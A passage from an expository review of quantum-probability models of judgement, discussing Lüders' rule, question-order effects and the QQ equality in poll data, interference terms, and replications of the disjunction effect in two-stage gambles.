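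Several other authors treat Lüders' rule as the natural extension of classical conditioning. *Quantum probabilities* (2010) describes it as the quantum analogue of Bayesian updating, and *A Reconstruction of Quantum Mechanics* (2013) derives it as the only way to condition a quantum state on a property. *Conditioning Accept-Desirability models in the context of AGM-like belief change* (2025), on how a person should revise which gambles she is willing to accept, obtains Lüders' rule and Bayesian updating from a single formula.

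In *Tossing Quantum Coins and Dice*, Yukalov (2021) argues that the probability given by Lüders' rule and classical conditional probability are different quantities, and that neither generalises the other. If a quantum coin comes up heads and is measured again at once, Lüders' rule gives probability 1 for heads and 0 for tails. For a classical coin, the probability of heads on the second toss, given heads on the first, is 1/2. Yukalov draws his conclusion because no choice of state turns the quantum values into the classical one. *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory* (2020) makes the same argument.

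But this compares a second look at one toss with a fresh toss. A second look at a classical coin lying on the table also gives a probability of 1 or 0, just as a repeated question does for the classical juror. Two separate tosses need a space with four axes, one for each pair of results, and for a fair coin the state is (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2). Projecting onto "heads on the first toss" keeps the first two components. After normalisation, the probability of heads on the second toss is 1/2, as it should be. Yukalov moves to a larger space later in the paper, and accepts that the conditional probability defined there generalises the classical one.

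He also considers representing an event by more than a line, but objects that nobody could say what this would mean for a coin. The meaning is clear for two tosses, because "heads on the first toss" includes two outcomes and so is represented by a plane.

The objection does apply to models in which every answer is a line in a plane. Two compatible questions in such a model must share the same pair of lines, so the answer to one fixes the answer to the other, and every conditional probability is 0 or 1. The juror's plane gives Pr(punish | guilty) = 3/4 only because the punishment axes are turned by 30°, which makes the questions incompatible. A modeller who wants the 3/4 in a plane must also accept figures such as 0.933.

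Yukalov's second worry is that a person whose whole state collapsed with every decision would lack a stable personality. He therefore represents the person's lasting features in a separate space and confines the collapse to the alternatives under consideration. A juror who answers "guilty" then settles that question but otherwise stays much the same.

Asano and colleagues prefer to avoid the word "collapse", which they think adds "a degree of conceptual mystification". In their account, the juror's density matrix changes gradually as she deliberates and takes in information. This seems closer to how people deliberate than a sudden jump. In the simplest case, the off-diagonal entries shrink towards zero while the diagonal entries stay the same, so S+ becomes the half-and-half mixture. However, the process ends with a probability of 0.5 for each verdict, so the model needs something more to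 explain why this juror gave the verdict she did.

### Epistemic and ontic uncertainty

Busemeyer and Bruza distinguish two kinds of uncertainty that the 0.5 in S+ might measure. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of a fact that already exists. If someone spins a pointer with her eyes shut, it comes to rest pointing more upward or more downward, but she does not know which. Ontic uncertainty means that there is no such fact yet. Many physicists believe this about an electron's spin before anyone measures it.

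Busemeyer and Bruza hold that a classical juror is like the pointer. At any moment during the trial she assigns some probability to guilt, which favours guilty if it is above a half and not guilty if it is below. If it favours guilty just before the judge asks, she will certainly answer "guilty". The prosecutor is uncertain only because he does not know her state. A quantum juror in superposition is like the electron. She has no verdict until the judge's request creates one, and more knowledge would not always remove the prosecutor's uncertainty.

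The description of the classical juror omits the case in which a Bayesian juror's credence (degree of belief) in guilt is exactly 0.5. Such a juror favours neither side, so she is undecided in the classical model too. The case is plausible, since Moreira and Wichert assign 0.5 to a classical juror who knows nothing about the trial. Busemeyer and Bruza could reply that exact balance is rare, whereas a quantum juror can be in superposition at 0.9 as well as at 0.5. But a classical juror at 0.9 is also uncertain. She has a definite degree of belief about a question that remains open for her, just as a quantum juror has a definite state vector.

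It is also doubtful that a juror who favours guilty will certainly say so. This follows only if she answers "guilty" whenever her credence exceeds a half, and that decision rule is not part of the probability axioms. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, so a conscientious juror with a credence of 0.6 should acquit. Other classical models make the answer itself random, so that a juror with a credence of 0.6 says "guilty" 60 per cent of the time, and her verdict cannot be predicted with certainty even if her credence is known exactly.

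Pothos and colleagues state in their overview that classical probability involves only epistemic uncertainty, though they refer readers to subtler accounts. Brody and colleagues, including Pothos, give a better description, in which classical probability does not distinguish between a coin still in mid-air, whose uncertainty is intrinsic, and a coin that has landed out of sight. Classical probability therefore does not imply that all uncertainty is ignorance.

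Quantum modellers disagree about whether the juror's uncertainty is ontic. According to *On the Foundations of the Brussels Operational-Realistic Approach to Cognition* (2015), most take the state vector to describe a participant's beliefs, while the Brussels group takes it to describe the real condition of the concept participants are thinking about. *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition* (2014) recommends the subjective reading because it fits the Bayesian tradition in psychology. *Quantum model for psychological measurements* (2014) treats a superposition as uncertainty about how the person will answer. If S+ describes somebody's beliefs, it has much the same status as a credence of 0.5, and the contrast between epistemic and ontic uncertainty no longer distinguishes quantum from classical probability.

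Pothos and Busemeyer cite the Kochen–Specker theorem to support the claim that no definite answer exists beforehand. The theorem shows that, in a space of three or more dimensions, one cannot mark every line "yes" or "no" in advance so that each full set of perpendicular lines contains exactly one "yes". Like Gleason's theorem, it does not apply to the juror's two-dimensional plane. It applies in larger spaces, but it relies on the same assumptions as Gleason's, which are hard to justify for a juror.

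Jurors could obey the Born rule without any ontic uncertainty. Suppose each juror has a state vector and a hidden number drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. When the judge asks about punishment, she answers "punish" if her number is below the Born probability for P, and "do not punish" otherwise. Her state then collapses and she receives a new number. She answers the guilt question the same way. A prosecutor who knew her state and her number could predict each answer with certainty, yet the answers of a large group of these jurors would match the quantum probabilities for any series of questions. So even a perfect fit between the quantum model and the data could not show that the uncertainty was ontic.

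Such a fit would exclude the more specific case of jurors who already have an answer to both questions and are unaffected by being asked. A single classical table would describe their answers, and Pr(punish) would have to lie between 1/4 and 3/4. *Sufficiency of the counterfactual account of Lüders' rule* (2025) proves more generally that if underlying states fix every answer in advance, and learning an answer only conditions the probabilities over those states, then all the questions must be compatible. This result does not apply to the jurors with hidden numbers, because each answer changes them.

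The more defensible part of Busemeyer and Bruza's argument concerns questions that people have not been asked. *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability* (2026) compares a classical and a quantum model of people who choose a move in a game without first saying what they expect their opponent to do. The classical model describes the decision in the same way whether or not anyone asks about that expectation, while the quantum model leaves the expectation unresolved until someone asks.

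This difference changes the juror's probability of punishing. Suppose a juror would punish with probability 3/4 after a verdict of guilty and 1/4 after a verdict of innocent. If nobody asks for a verdict, a Bayesian with a credence of 0.5 in guilt must punish with probability 0.5, whereas a juror in S+ punishes with probability 0.933. A classical table with other conditional probabilities could also produce 0.933, so an experimenter has to measure the punishment rate among jurors who give no verdict as well as the rates among those who have just given a verdict of guilty or innocent.

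## Incompatible questions and the order of judgements

A court that wants both a verdict and a view on punishment has to ask for one first. The order makes no difference in the classical table, because "guilty and punish" and "punish and guilty" are the same cell, but it can make a large difference in the quantum model.

### Projectors that do not commute

Two questions are compatible if their projectors commute, meaning that applying them in either order has the same effect on every vector. Otherwise the questions are incompatible. For the juror's two questions, one can check this by multiplying the matrices in both orders, where the projector on the right acts first.

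```
M(P) M(G) = [ 3/4   0 ]      M(G) M(P) = [ 3/4  √3/4 ]
            [ √3/4  0 ]                  [  0    0   ]
```

The products differ, so guilt and punishment are incompatible questions.

If every pair of questions commutes, linear algebra guarantees that one set of perpendicular axes can represent them all, as in the four-axis version of the juror's table. Each axis then works like an outcome in a sample space, so quantum and classical probability can differ only when some questions are incompatible.

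A model can also treat some questions as compatible and others as incompatible. Trueblood, Yearsley and Pothos (2017), in *A Quantum Probability Framework for Human Probabilistic Inference*, consider someone judging whether diet and exercise will lead to weight loss, which involves three yes-or-no variables. If all three are compatible, the model is fully classical and needs 2³ = 8 dimensions. If none are compatible, two dimensions are enough. A four-dimensional model treats only some of them as compatible.

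Wang and Busemeyer (2015) suggest in *Reintroducing the Concept of Complementarity into Psychology* that experience makes questions compatible for a particular person. Keeping a separate axis for every combination of answers takes mental effort, so they propose that people do it only for combinations they have often met. This fits experiments by Trueblood and colleagues, in which classical representations described people's judgements better as they became familiar with the task. It also fits field experiments during the American presidential elections of 1988 and 1992, in which the effect of question order on opinions about the issues shrank as polling day approached. But almost any theory would predict the same decline if voters' opinions had simply become firmer.

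Wang and Busemeyer concede that for now researchers can only guess which questions are compatible and then test the guess. The usual sign of incompatibility is an order effect, which is what incompatibility is supposed to explain. An order effect alone is therefore poor evidence for the quantum model. The model has to predict something about the size or pattern of the effect.

### The juror answers in both orders

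The juror starts in the state S+. If the judge asks about guilt first, she says "guilty" with probability 0.5 and her state collapses to G. From G she answers "punish" with probability 3/4, so "guilty, then punish" has probability 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. If he asks about punishment first, she says "punish" with probability 0.933 and her state collapses to P. From P she answers "guilty" with probability 3/4, so "punish, then guilty" has probability 0.933 × 0.75 = 0.700. The probabilities of the other combinations are calculated in the same way.

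| Answers | Guilt asked first | Punishment asked first |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty, punish | 0.375 | 0.700 |
| Guilty, do not punish | 0.125 | 0.017 |
| Innocent, punish | 0.125 | 0.233 |
| Innocent, do not punish | 0.375 | 0.050 |

The guilt-first column is identical to the classical table. When jurors judge punishment first, 560 of 800 give the harshest pair of answers instead of 300, and the share who say "guilty" rises from 0.5 to 0.717.

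On the psychological reading, the first answer sets the context for the second. A juror who has just said that the defendant should be punished considers the defendant's guilt from that point of view. Wang and Busemeyer connect this with the view, common among survey researchers, that people form most opinions when asked rather than retrieving them from memory. The quantum model expresses that view mathematically, but one can hold the view without accepting the model.

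Incompatibility also implies an uncertainty relation. No state in the juror's plane makes both "guilty" and "punish" certain. The sum of their probabilities is highest in the state halfway between G and P, 15° from each, where both answers have probability 0.933 and the sum is 1.866. If the axes were 45° apart, the highest sum would be 1.707.

The strict trade-off, in which certainty about one question rules out certainty about the other, applies to models in which every answer is a line. It fits poorly with ordinary experience, since many people are sure both that a man is guilty and that he should be punished. A model with larger subspaces can accommodate them. If the subspaces for "guilty" and "punish" share a direction, a state along that direction makes both answers certain, even though the questions remain incompatible.

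### The QQ equality

Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, derived a prediction that holds whatever the state, the angles and the number of dimensions. They named it the quantum question equality, or QQ equality. It says that the proportion of people who give the same answer to both questions, either two yeses or two noes, does not depend on the order:

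p(A yes, then B yes) + p(A no, then B no) = p(B yes, then A yes) + p(B no, then A no)

In the proof, A and B are the projectors onto the two "yes" answers, and 1 is the identity operator, which leaves every vector unchanged. The "no" projectors are therefore 1 − A and 1 − B.

1. The probability of "yes" to A and then "yes" to B is |BAS|². A projector is symmetric and does not change when squared, so this equals the inner product of S with ABAS.
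2. For the same reason, the probability of two noes is the inner product of S with (1 − A)(1 − B)(1 − A)S.
3. Multiplying out the brackets gives (1 − A)(1 − B)(1 − A) = 1 − A − B + AB + BA − ABA.
4. Adding the ABA of step 1 leaves 1 − A − B + AB + BA. Exchanging A and B does not change this expression, so the total is the same in both orders.

In the juror's example the total is 0.375 + 0.375 = 0.75 with guilt first and 0.700 + 0.050 = 0.75 with punishment first. The expression in step 4 is a matrix with 3/4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so here the total is 0.75 for every state. In a larger space the total varies from state to state, but the order of the questions still makes no difference to it.

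The equality therefore permits order effects but restricts their pattern. The probability of "guilty, punish" rose by 0.325 when the punishment question came first, and that of "innocent, do not punish" fell by the same amount. Equivalently, the total probability of answering yes to one question and no to the other must be the same in both orders.

If it holds for each person, it also holds for the average over any population, even one whose members have different states and different axes. This is not true of the reciprocity equations, which concern conditional rather than joint probabilities.

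One condition limits it. Nothing except the first answer may alter the respondent's state between the two questions.

### Polls and surveys

The best-known test uses a Gallup poll of 1,002 Americans from September 1997, one of four examples in a review of question order by Moore (2002). Half the sample heard "Do you generally think Bill Clinton is honest and trustworthy?" and then the same question about Al Gore, and the other half heard them in the opposite order. Fifty per cent said yes for Clinton when he came first and 57 per cent when he came after Gore. For Gore, 68 per cent said yes when he came first and 60 per cent when he came after Clinton. The gap between them shrank from 18 points when each came first to 3 when each came second, which Moore called a consistency effect.

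Wang and Busemeyer counted each combination of answers, leaving out people who did not say yes or no to both questions. That left 447 people who were asked the questions in one order and 432 who were asked them in the other.

| Answers | Clinton first (%) | Gore first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 49.0 | 56.3 |
| Clinton yes, Gore no | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| Clinton no, Gore yes | 17.7 | 19.9 |
| No to both | 28.9 | 21.3 |
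| **Same answer to both** | **77.9** | **77.6** |

The share answering yes to both questions rose by about seven points when the Gore question came first, the share answering no to both fell by nearly eight, and the sum of the two shares hardly changed. They ran the same check on Moore's other three examples and on two of their own laboratory experiments.

| Questions | Same answer, one order (%) | Same answer, other order (%) | Difference (points) |
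|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton and Gore honest | 77.9 | 77.6 | 0.3 |
| Gingrich and Dole honest | 59.7 | 59.4 | 0.3 |
| Racial hostility, poll | 82.1 | 80.2 | 1.9 |
| Rose and Jackson, Hall of Fame | 65.8 | 81.0 | 15.1 |
| Racial hostility, laboratory | 64.7 | 72.2 | 7.6 |
| Affirmative action, laboratory | 79.7 | 84.0 | 4.3 |

Only the Rose and Jackson poll departs significantly from the equality. The two laboratory results support it less strongly than they seem to, because each experiment had only about 110 people per order. With samples of that size, a gap of up to roughly twelve points would not have been statistically significant.

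The Rose and Jackson poll asked whether two disgraced baseball players should be eligible for the Hall of Fame. Few respondents knew much about them, so the interviewers explained before each question what the player had done. Wang and Busemeyer argue that this broke the condition on the equality, since respondents learned something new between their two answers, and that the model predicts the equality would fail here. *Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (2015) objects that one could treat each explanation as part of the question that follows. The poll would then consist of two longer questions with nothing between them, and the equality should hold, at least roughly.

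The objection is not decisive. New information would naturally rotate the state vector before the question projects it, and a rotation followed by a projection is not itself a projection, so the proof no longer applies. But the people who exempted surveys with intervening information already had the data. The exemption would be more convincing if somebody had sorted the surveys by whether they included such information before looking at the results.

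Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014) later ran a much larger test in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, using 70 national surveys in the United States with between 651 and 3,006 participants each. They reported strong support for the equality. Busemeyer and Wang plot each survey as a point. The horizontal axis shows how much the order changed the share answering yes to A and no to B, and the vertical axis shows the change for no to A and yes to B. If the equality holds exactly, every point lies on a line through the origin with slope −1. The correlation was −0.82.

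This is impressive for a prediction with nothing to adjust, but a correlation measures how closely points fit some straight line, which may not be the predicted one. Sampling error also limits each test. With 500 people in each order, a departure of five percentage points could easily go undetected. The 70 surveys also cover fewer than 70 topics. According to the list of questions given by Boyer-Kassem and colleagues, 26 surveys asked whether people approved of the president and whether they were satisfied with the way things were going, and another 15 asked about the Republican and Democratic leaders in Congress.

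### Reciprocity and the number of dimensions

Models that represent every answer as a line must also obey the law of reciprocity, which the answers in the Clinton and Gore poll violate badly. Of the people who were asked about Clinton first and called him honest, 92 per cent then called Gore honest. Of those who were asked about Gore first and called him honest, 74 per cent then called Clinton honest. The corresponding figures for "no" are 62 and 89 per cent. A model with one angle for everybody would make all four figures equal, yet the same answers satisfy the QQ equality almost perfectly.

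Boyer-Kassem and colleagues tested the law on data from the 70 surveys and the two laboratory experiments. For each data set they made six comparisons between conditional frequencies that should be equal, with a strict correction for multiple comparisons. At least one comparison failed in 65 of the 72 data sets, and the median number of failures was four. The seven data sets that passed showed no order effect, so a classical model would be enough for them. For these data, the simplest quantum model is therefore either wrong or unnecessary. The seven also tended to have smaller samples, which makes a failure harder to detect.

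Quantum modellers reply by using larger subspaces, for which the law of reciprocity need not hold. The proof of the QQ equality works for subspaces of any size, and a weaker kind of reciprocity still holds. The state can be projected onto the subspace for "yes" to A and separately onto the one for "yes" to B. The angle between the two projections is the same whichever question is taken first, and Wang and Busemeyer use its cosine as an index of how similar the questions seem to respondents. For Clinton and Gore, they estimate the cosine from the order effect on each man and get 0.840 and 0.842. This agreement adds no evidence beyond the QQ equality, because algebra shows that the two estimates are equal exactly when the QQ equality holds.

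The QQ equality is the one firm prediction the larger model still makes about any pair of questions, so the survey evidence depends almost entirely on that equation. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues also complain that the published applications do not always state how many dimensions they use.

Reciprocity fits better when people estimate probabilities themselves. Psychologists have long known of the inverse fallacy, in which people confuse the probability of A given B with that of B given A. For instance, someone may confuse the chance that a guilty man's blood matches the sample with the chance that a man whose blood matches is guilty. Trueblood and colleagues count this as reciprocity and use a model with few dimensions to explain both it and the order effects in the same experiments. Lines may describe quick estimates about unfamiliar matters but fail for political opinions. Individual differences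 also suggest this, since the best-fitting representation varied with people's scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers.

### Other routes to the same equality

Wang and Busemeyer argue that classical models generally will not satisfy the QQ equality. A Bayesian model that gives each question order its own probability table can fit any order effect, so it predicts nothing about the pattern. A Markov model, in which a person moves between states with fixed probabilities, can include memory of the first answer, but it does not require the totals for the two orders to match. These arguments show that the equality does not follow from classical probability alone, but they leave open whether some simple classical mechanism produces it.

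In *Classic-Probability Accounts of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects in Human Judgments*, Kellen, Singmann and Batchelder (2018) explained these effects with a class of classical models they call repeat-choice models. Suppose each respondent has a settled opinion on both questions but, with probability r, repeats her first answer instead of giving her real opinion on the second. Let s be the share of people whose two opinions agree. The share who give the same answer twice is then r + (1 − r)s, whichever question comes first. The order still matters, because the opinion that people repeat depends on which question came first.

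This simple version fits the Clinton and Gore poll well. Suppose that 47 per cent think both men honest, 5 per cent only Clinton, 28 per cent only Gore and 20 per cent neither, and that one respondent in three answers the second question by repeating the first answer. With Clinton first, yes to both has probability 1/3 × 0.52 + 2/3 × 0.47 = 0.487, against 0.490 in the poll. With Gore first it is 1/3 × 0.75 + 2/3 × 0.47 = 0.563, which matches the poll. All eight percentages are within a point and a half of the poll's. The model explains the order effect by some respondents' wish to seem consistent, without superposition.

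A classical account of all the surveys needs a richer mechanism than the plain repetition in the simple version. That version implies that question order does not change either share of people who say yes to one question and no to the other, but the correlation of −0.82 suggests that these two shares change in opposite directions. It also predicts that more people will say yes to both questions when the more popular politician comes first. In the Gingrich and Dole poll, Dole was the more popular, but fewer people said yes to both when he came first.

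Busemeyer, Ozawa and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgment and decision*, describe a richer quantum model by Ozawa and Khrennikov. In this model, every person starts with a definite belief about both questions, and the population contains three types of people.

- Some people report their beliefs and change nothing.
- Some, after answering one question, adjust the other belief if necessary so that it disagrees with the answer.
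- Some adjust the other belief so that it agrees.

The model satisfies the QQ equality because people who adjust towards agreement give the same answer to both questions in either order, those who adjust towards disagreement never do, and order does not affect the rest. Order effects arise because the answer to the first question determines which belief people adjust. The model uses the notation of quantum measurement theory, but nobody in it is in a superposition. It was designed to explain why people repeat an earlier answer after an intervening question, which the standard projection model cannot do when there are order effects.

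Data that violated the equality would not rule out a quantum model either. According to Tull and Ozawa, the equality holds in every model whose questions are projections. Quantum theory also allows more general, blurred measurements, and Lebedev and Khrennikov (2018), in *Quantum-like modeling of the order effect in decision making*, showed that these can violate it. A violation would therefore count against projections, as *Quantum-like cognition and decision making in the light of quantum measurement theory* (2025) acknowledges, but a modeller could switch to another kind of quantum measurement. Data that satisfy the equality are consistent with projections, but also with a population of three types of people and, in some polls, with respondents who simply repeat an earlier answer. The surveys establish a rather surprising regularity in how people answer pairs of questions, but their support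 for the quantum explanation is much weaker.

### Evidence heard in different orders

The order of evidence can also affect jurors' judgements, because they hear one side's case before the other's. For a Bayesian juror, the probability of guilt given both sides' evidence is the same whichever side she heard first. McKenzie and colleagues (2002) asked people to imagine that they were jurors and rate their confidence in guilt after hearing both cases. Confidence was 0.72 when a strong prosecution came before a weak defence and 0.75 when the order was reversed, as quoted by Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025) in *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*. This is a small recency effect, meaning that the evidence heard last counted for more.

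Trueblood and Busemeyer (2011) built a quantum model for judgements of this kind. It treats the two sides' cases as incompatible, so a juror who hears the prosecution first assesses the defence's evidence from a position that the prosecution's evidence has already changed. In the main rival model, anchoring and adjustment, a juror starts from an initial figure, the anchor, and shifts it part of the way towards each new piece of evidence. A juror who begins at 0.5 and always moves halfway, towards 1 for the prosecution and towards 0 for the defence, goes to 0.75 and then 0.375 if the prosecution speaks first, and to 0.25 and then 0.625 if the defence does, so this model also gives the last speaker the advantage.

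Both models produce recency, so only a close comparison of their fit can distinguish them. Busemeyer and Wang report that the quantum model predicted order effects in large laboratory experiments more accurately than a traditional anchoring model, and that traditional anchoring models also fail on the 70 surveys. This is evidence against those versions of anchoring. But the difference between 0.72 and 0.75 is a weak basis for choosing between theories, and the comparison does not test other kinds of classical models.

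The direction of the effect also varies. Some studies of legal judgement have found that early evidence counts for more, and Pennington and Hastie (1992) argued that the most important factor is whether the evidence arrives as a coherent story. A quantum model can yield either direction if the modeller chooses suitable angles. Wojciechowski and colleagues criticise Bayesian models that add the order as an extra event, because these models do not predict when recency will occur. A quantum modeller who picks the angles after seeing the data is open to the same criticism.

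Their own experiment is the most realistic recent test. In Poland, 40 judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 attorneys and 40 people without legal training each read summaries of six real criminal cases. One half of each summary pointed to guilt and the other to innocence, and the order of the halves varied. Participants rated guilt from 1 to 10 at the end, and for some cases also halfway through. Final ratings leaned towards whichever half came last (p < 0.001). Both the legal professionals and the lay people showed this effect. There was no reliable evidence that any group was less prone to it, although with only 18 prosecutors the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

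The participants read the booklets at home, so nobody could check that they read the halves in the intended order, but a laboratory follow-up reproduced the effect in its first phase. The result is evidence against the view that jurors weigh the two halves as a Bayesian would, with order making no difference. It does not favour the quantum model over anchoring, since a juror who always moves halfway towards the latest evidence would show the same effect.

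## Interference, total probability and conjunctions

A juror in state S+ answers "punish" with probability 0.933 if the judge asks only about punishment. If the juror has to give a verdict first, the probability is 0.375 + 0.125 = 0.5. The difference of 0.433 is the interference term, the amount by which a quantum probability departs from the law of total probability.

### Inserting "guilty or innocent"

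The classical law replaces "punish" with "punish, and either guilty or innocent" and splits the result in two. The quantum calculation does the same with projectors. M(G) and M(I) add up to the identity matrix, so their sum can go between M(P) and the state without altering anything:

M(P)S = M(P)M(G)S + M(P)M(I)S

For S+ the calculation has four steps.

1. Take the route through "guilty". M(G) leaves (1/√2, 0), and M(P) turns this into a vector of length 0.612 along P. Its squared length is 0.375, the probability of "guilty, then punish".
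2. Take the route through "innocent". M(I) leaves (0, 1/√2), and M(P) turns this into a vector of length 0.354 along P. Its squared length is 0.125, the probability of "innocent, then punish".
3. Add the two vectors. Both point the same way along P, so the sum has length 0.966.
4. Square it. Since (x + y)² = x² + y² + 2xy, the result is 0.375 + 0.125 + 0.433 = 0.933.

In S−, the "innocent" component has the opposite sign, so the second vector points the other way and the lengths subtract. The probability is 0.375 + 0.125 − 0.433 = 0.067. For the mixture, the prosecutor averages probabilities over two kinds of juror instead of adding their vectors, so the interference is 0 and the probability is 0.5.

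When "punish" is a line, the general formula is

Pr(P) = Pr(G, then P) + Pr(I, then P) + 2√(Pr(G, then P) × Pr(I, then P)) × cos θ

where θ is the difference in phase between the two routes. It is 0° for S+ and 180° for S−. For the state (1, i)/√2 it is 90°, so the interference vanishes. When "punish" is a larger subspace, the two vectors need not lie along one line, and the interference term is twice their inner product (or twice its real part, if the numbers are complex).

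"Do not punish" also has an interference term, which is −0.433 in S+. The interference terms for "punish" and "do not punish" always add up to 0, because the probabilities of the two answers add up to 1 whether or not the juror gives a verdict first.

If the questions are compatible, there is no interference. In the four-axis version of the juror's table, the route through "guilty" ends on the first axis and the route through "innocent" ends on the third. These axes are perpendicular, so the inner product is zero.

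Moreira and Wichert derive the interference term twice, and the first derivation is wrong. They take two mutually exclusive events, add their amplitudes and square the sum, which puts an interference term into the probability of "A or B". For the juror's two verdicts this gives 1/2 + 1/2 + cos θ, so "guilty or innocent" would have probability 2 in S+ and 0 in S−, when it should be 1 in every state. Their calculation adds the amplitudes as if they belonged to the same vector, but they belong to G and I, which are perpendicular. The cross term therefore contains the inner product of G and I, which is 0. Moreira and Wichert notice that their formula can exceed 1 and divide by a normalising factor, but no factor can raise the 0 for S− to 1.

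Their second derivation starts from the law of total probability and correctly places the interference in a further event that a person can reach through either alternative. They rescale here too, because they leave the phases free, and the probabilities of the further event and its opposite may then add up to more than 1. Suppose a modeller gives "punish" and "do not punish" the same phase difference of 0°. Both probabilities come out at 0.933, and dividing each by their total of 1.866 gives 0.5, so rescaling removes the effect the formula was meant to capture. Projectors make rescaling unnecessary, since P and N are perpendicular and fix each other's phases.

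### Attack or withdraw

Busemeyer, Wang and Lambert-Mogiliansky (2009) looked for interference in a task with drawings of faces. The faces varied in width and lip thickness, and participants chose whether to "attack" or "withdraw". They had learned from instructions and long training with feedback how these features related to two groups, "good guys" and "bad guys", and to the right action. In one condition participants said which group the face belonged to before choosing an action, and in the other they only chose an action.

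Busemeyer and Wang (2015) give the results for faces that were more likely to be bad guys. Participants who categorised first called 83 per cent of these faces bad and attacked 63 per cent of those. They called the other 17 per cent good and attacked 41 per cent of those. Overall, they attacked 59 per cent of the time (0.83 × 0.63 + 0.17 × 0.41 = 0.59). Participants who only chose an action attacked 69 per cent of the time.

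The gap between 0.59 and 0.69 is statistically significant. More importantly, 0.69 is higher than both 0.63 and 0.41, so no change in the share of faces called "bad" could raise the classical total to 0.69. A Markov model, in which each participant settles on one category before acting, whether or not they are asked to state it, predicts the same probability of attacking in both conditions. In the quantum account, participants who skip the categorisation stay in a superposition of "good" and "bad", and the two routes to "attack" reinforce each other.

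How strongly this result supports the quantum account depends on how many other results the account could have fitted. The route to "attack" through "bad" has probability 0.523 and the route through "good" 0.070. Given these values and the matching ones for "withdraw", the interference can be anything from −0.35 to +0.35 depending on the phase, so the model could have fitted any attack rate between 0.24 and 0.94. The experiment is good evidence against the simple Markov model, but it supports the quantum model only if something else fixes the phase in advance.

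### The two-stage gamble

Most of the argument about total probability concerns an experiment by Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir (1992). They asked people to imagine that they had just played a gamble with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and offered them the same gamble again. In one version, the same 98 people considered three cases several days apart. 69 per cent played again when told they had won the first round, 59 per cent when told they had lost, and only 36 per cent when not told the result. In a second version, with a separate group for each case, the figures were 69, 57 and 38 per cent.

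Tversky and Shafir called this the disjunction effect and took it to violate the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle. Under this principle, someone who would choose an action knowing that an event had occurred, and would also choose it knowing that the event had not occurred, should choose it without knowing which is the case. In their explanation, a winner has spare money to gamble and a loser wants to recover his losses, but neither reason comes to mind for someone who does not know the result.

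Quantum modellers noticed that the figures also seem to break the law of total probability, because a weighted average of 69 and 59 per cent cannot be 36 per cent. With equal weights the classical total is 64 per cent, so the interference term would be −0.28. In the face task it was +0.10. The general rules of quantum probability do not determine which sign to expect.

A quantum model of this gamble needs a larger space than the juror's plane. In a plane, the probabilities of "punish" from G and from I must add up to 1, as 3/4 and 1/4 do. The gamble's probabilities, 0.69 and 0.59, add up to 1.28.

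### Attempts to repeat it

The effect has been hard to reproduce. Kuhberger, Komunska and Perner (2001), in *The Disjunction Effect*, ran four experiments and found no significant disjunction effect in any of them. The experiments used the original stakes converted into Austrian schillings, smaller stakes with separate groups, smaller stakes with the same people in all three conditions, and real money. Moreira and Wichert's table of results gives 72, 47 and 48 per cent for this study. The last figure lies between the other two, so these data satisfy the classical law, although Moreira and Wichert present the table as evidence against it. Their average for the three studies they list, 68, 50 and 42 per cent, hides this exception.

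*The Disjunction Effect in two-stage simulated gambles*, by Broekaert, Busemeyer and Pothos, lists how many people in several studies gave each combination of three answers. The percentages below come from adding up these counts.

| Study | Participants | After a win | After a loss | Result unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Shafir, same people | 98 | 69 | 59 | 36 |
| Kuhberger and colleagues, same people | 35 | 80 | 37 | 43 |
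| Lambdin and Burdsal (2007) | 55 | 64 | 47 | 38 |
| Broekaert and colleagues, known results first | 407 | 60 | 73 | 67 |
| Broekaert and colleagues, unknown result first | 415 | 58 | 65 | 70 |

Only the first and third rows show the effect that Tversky and Shafir described. In the third row, the gap between 47 and 38 per cent amounts to five people. (Moreira and Wichert's table gives 63, 45 and 41 for this study, a gap of four points.) The last two rows show results for one of several payoff sizes in an online experiment with 1,119 people in all. The rate for the unknown result fell between the other two when participants dealt with the known results first, but was above both when the unknown result came first.

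Broekaert and colleagues explained this by people's attitude to risk. The more risk-averse participants played less often than the law of total probability allows when the unknown case came last, and more often than it allows when it came first. The less risk-averse participants showed neither effect. Broekaert and colleagues concluded that a logistic model and a Markov model could not accommodate these data, while a quantum model built on the same plan as the Markov model could. The finding also casts doubt on the original interpretation, because if the direction of the effect depends on which questions came first, ignorance of the result cannot be the only cause, and something must carry over from one answer to the next.

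Ziano and colleagues (2021) repeated the study with 890 online participants. FORRT's *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. In another of Tversky and Shafir's problems, people pay to postpone a decision until they learn a piece of news, and this effect was at least as strong as before. The effect in the gamble did not replicate. On a scale from 0 to 1, its size fell from 0.26 in the original study to 0.11, with a confidence interval that included zero.

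Each person's combination of answers seems to test the sure-thing principle more directly than average rates do. Of Tversky and Shafir's 98 participants, 26 played after a win and after a loss but declined when they did not know the outcome, while 14 played in all three cases. Lambdin and Burdsal argued that only the answers of people who played in both known cases can test the principle. Broekaert and colleagues objected that people's choices are partly random. A person who plays with probability 0.7 in every case will play in both known cases and decline in the unknown one 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, or about 15 per cent, of the time, even if her preferences are consistent. Broekaert and colleagues found no evidence in their own data that people violated the sure-thing principle.

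### Does the effect break the law of total probability?

Even where the effect is real, it need not conflict with classical probability. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens (2025), in *The disjunction effect does not violate the Law of Total Probability*, give a simple example. Half of a population would play again only if told that they had won, and the other half only if told that they had lost. The rates of playing again are 50 per cent after a win, 50 per cent after a loss and 0 when the result is unknown, a far stronger disjunction effect than Tversky and Shafir's. Yet every person has a definite and reasonable policy, and nobody violates the sure-thing principle, because nobody would play both after a win and after a loss.

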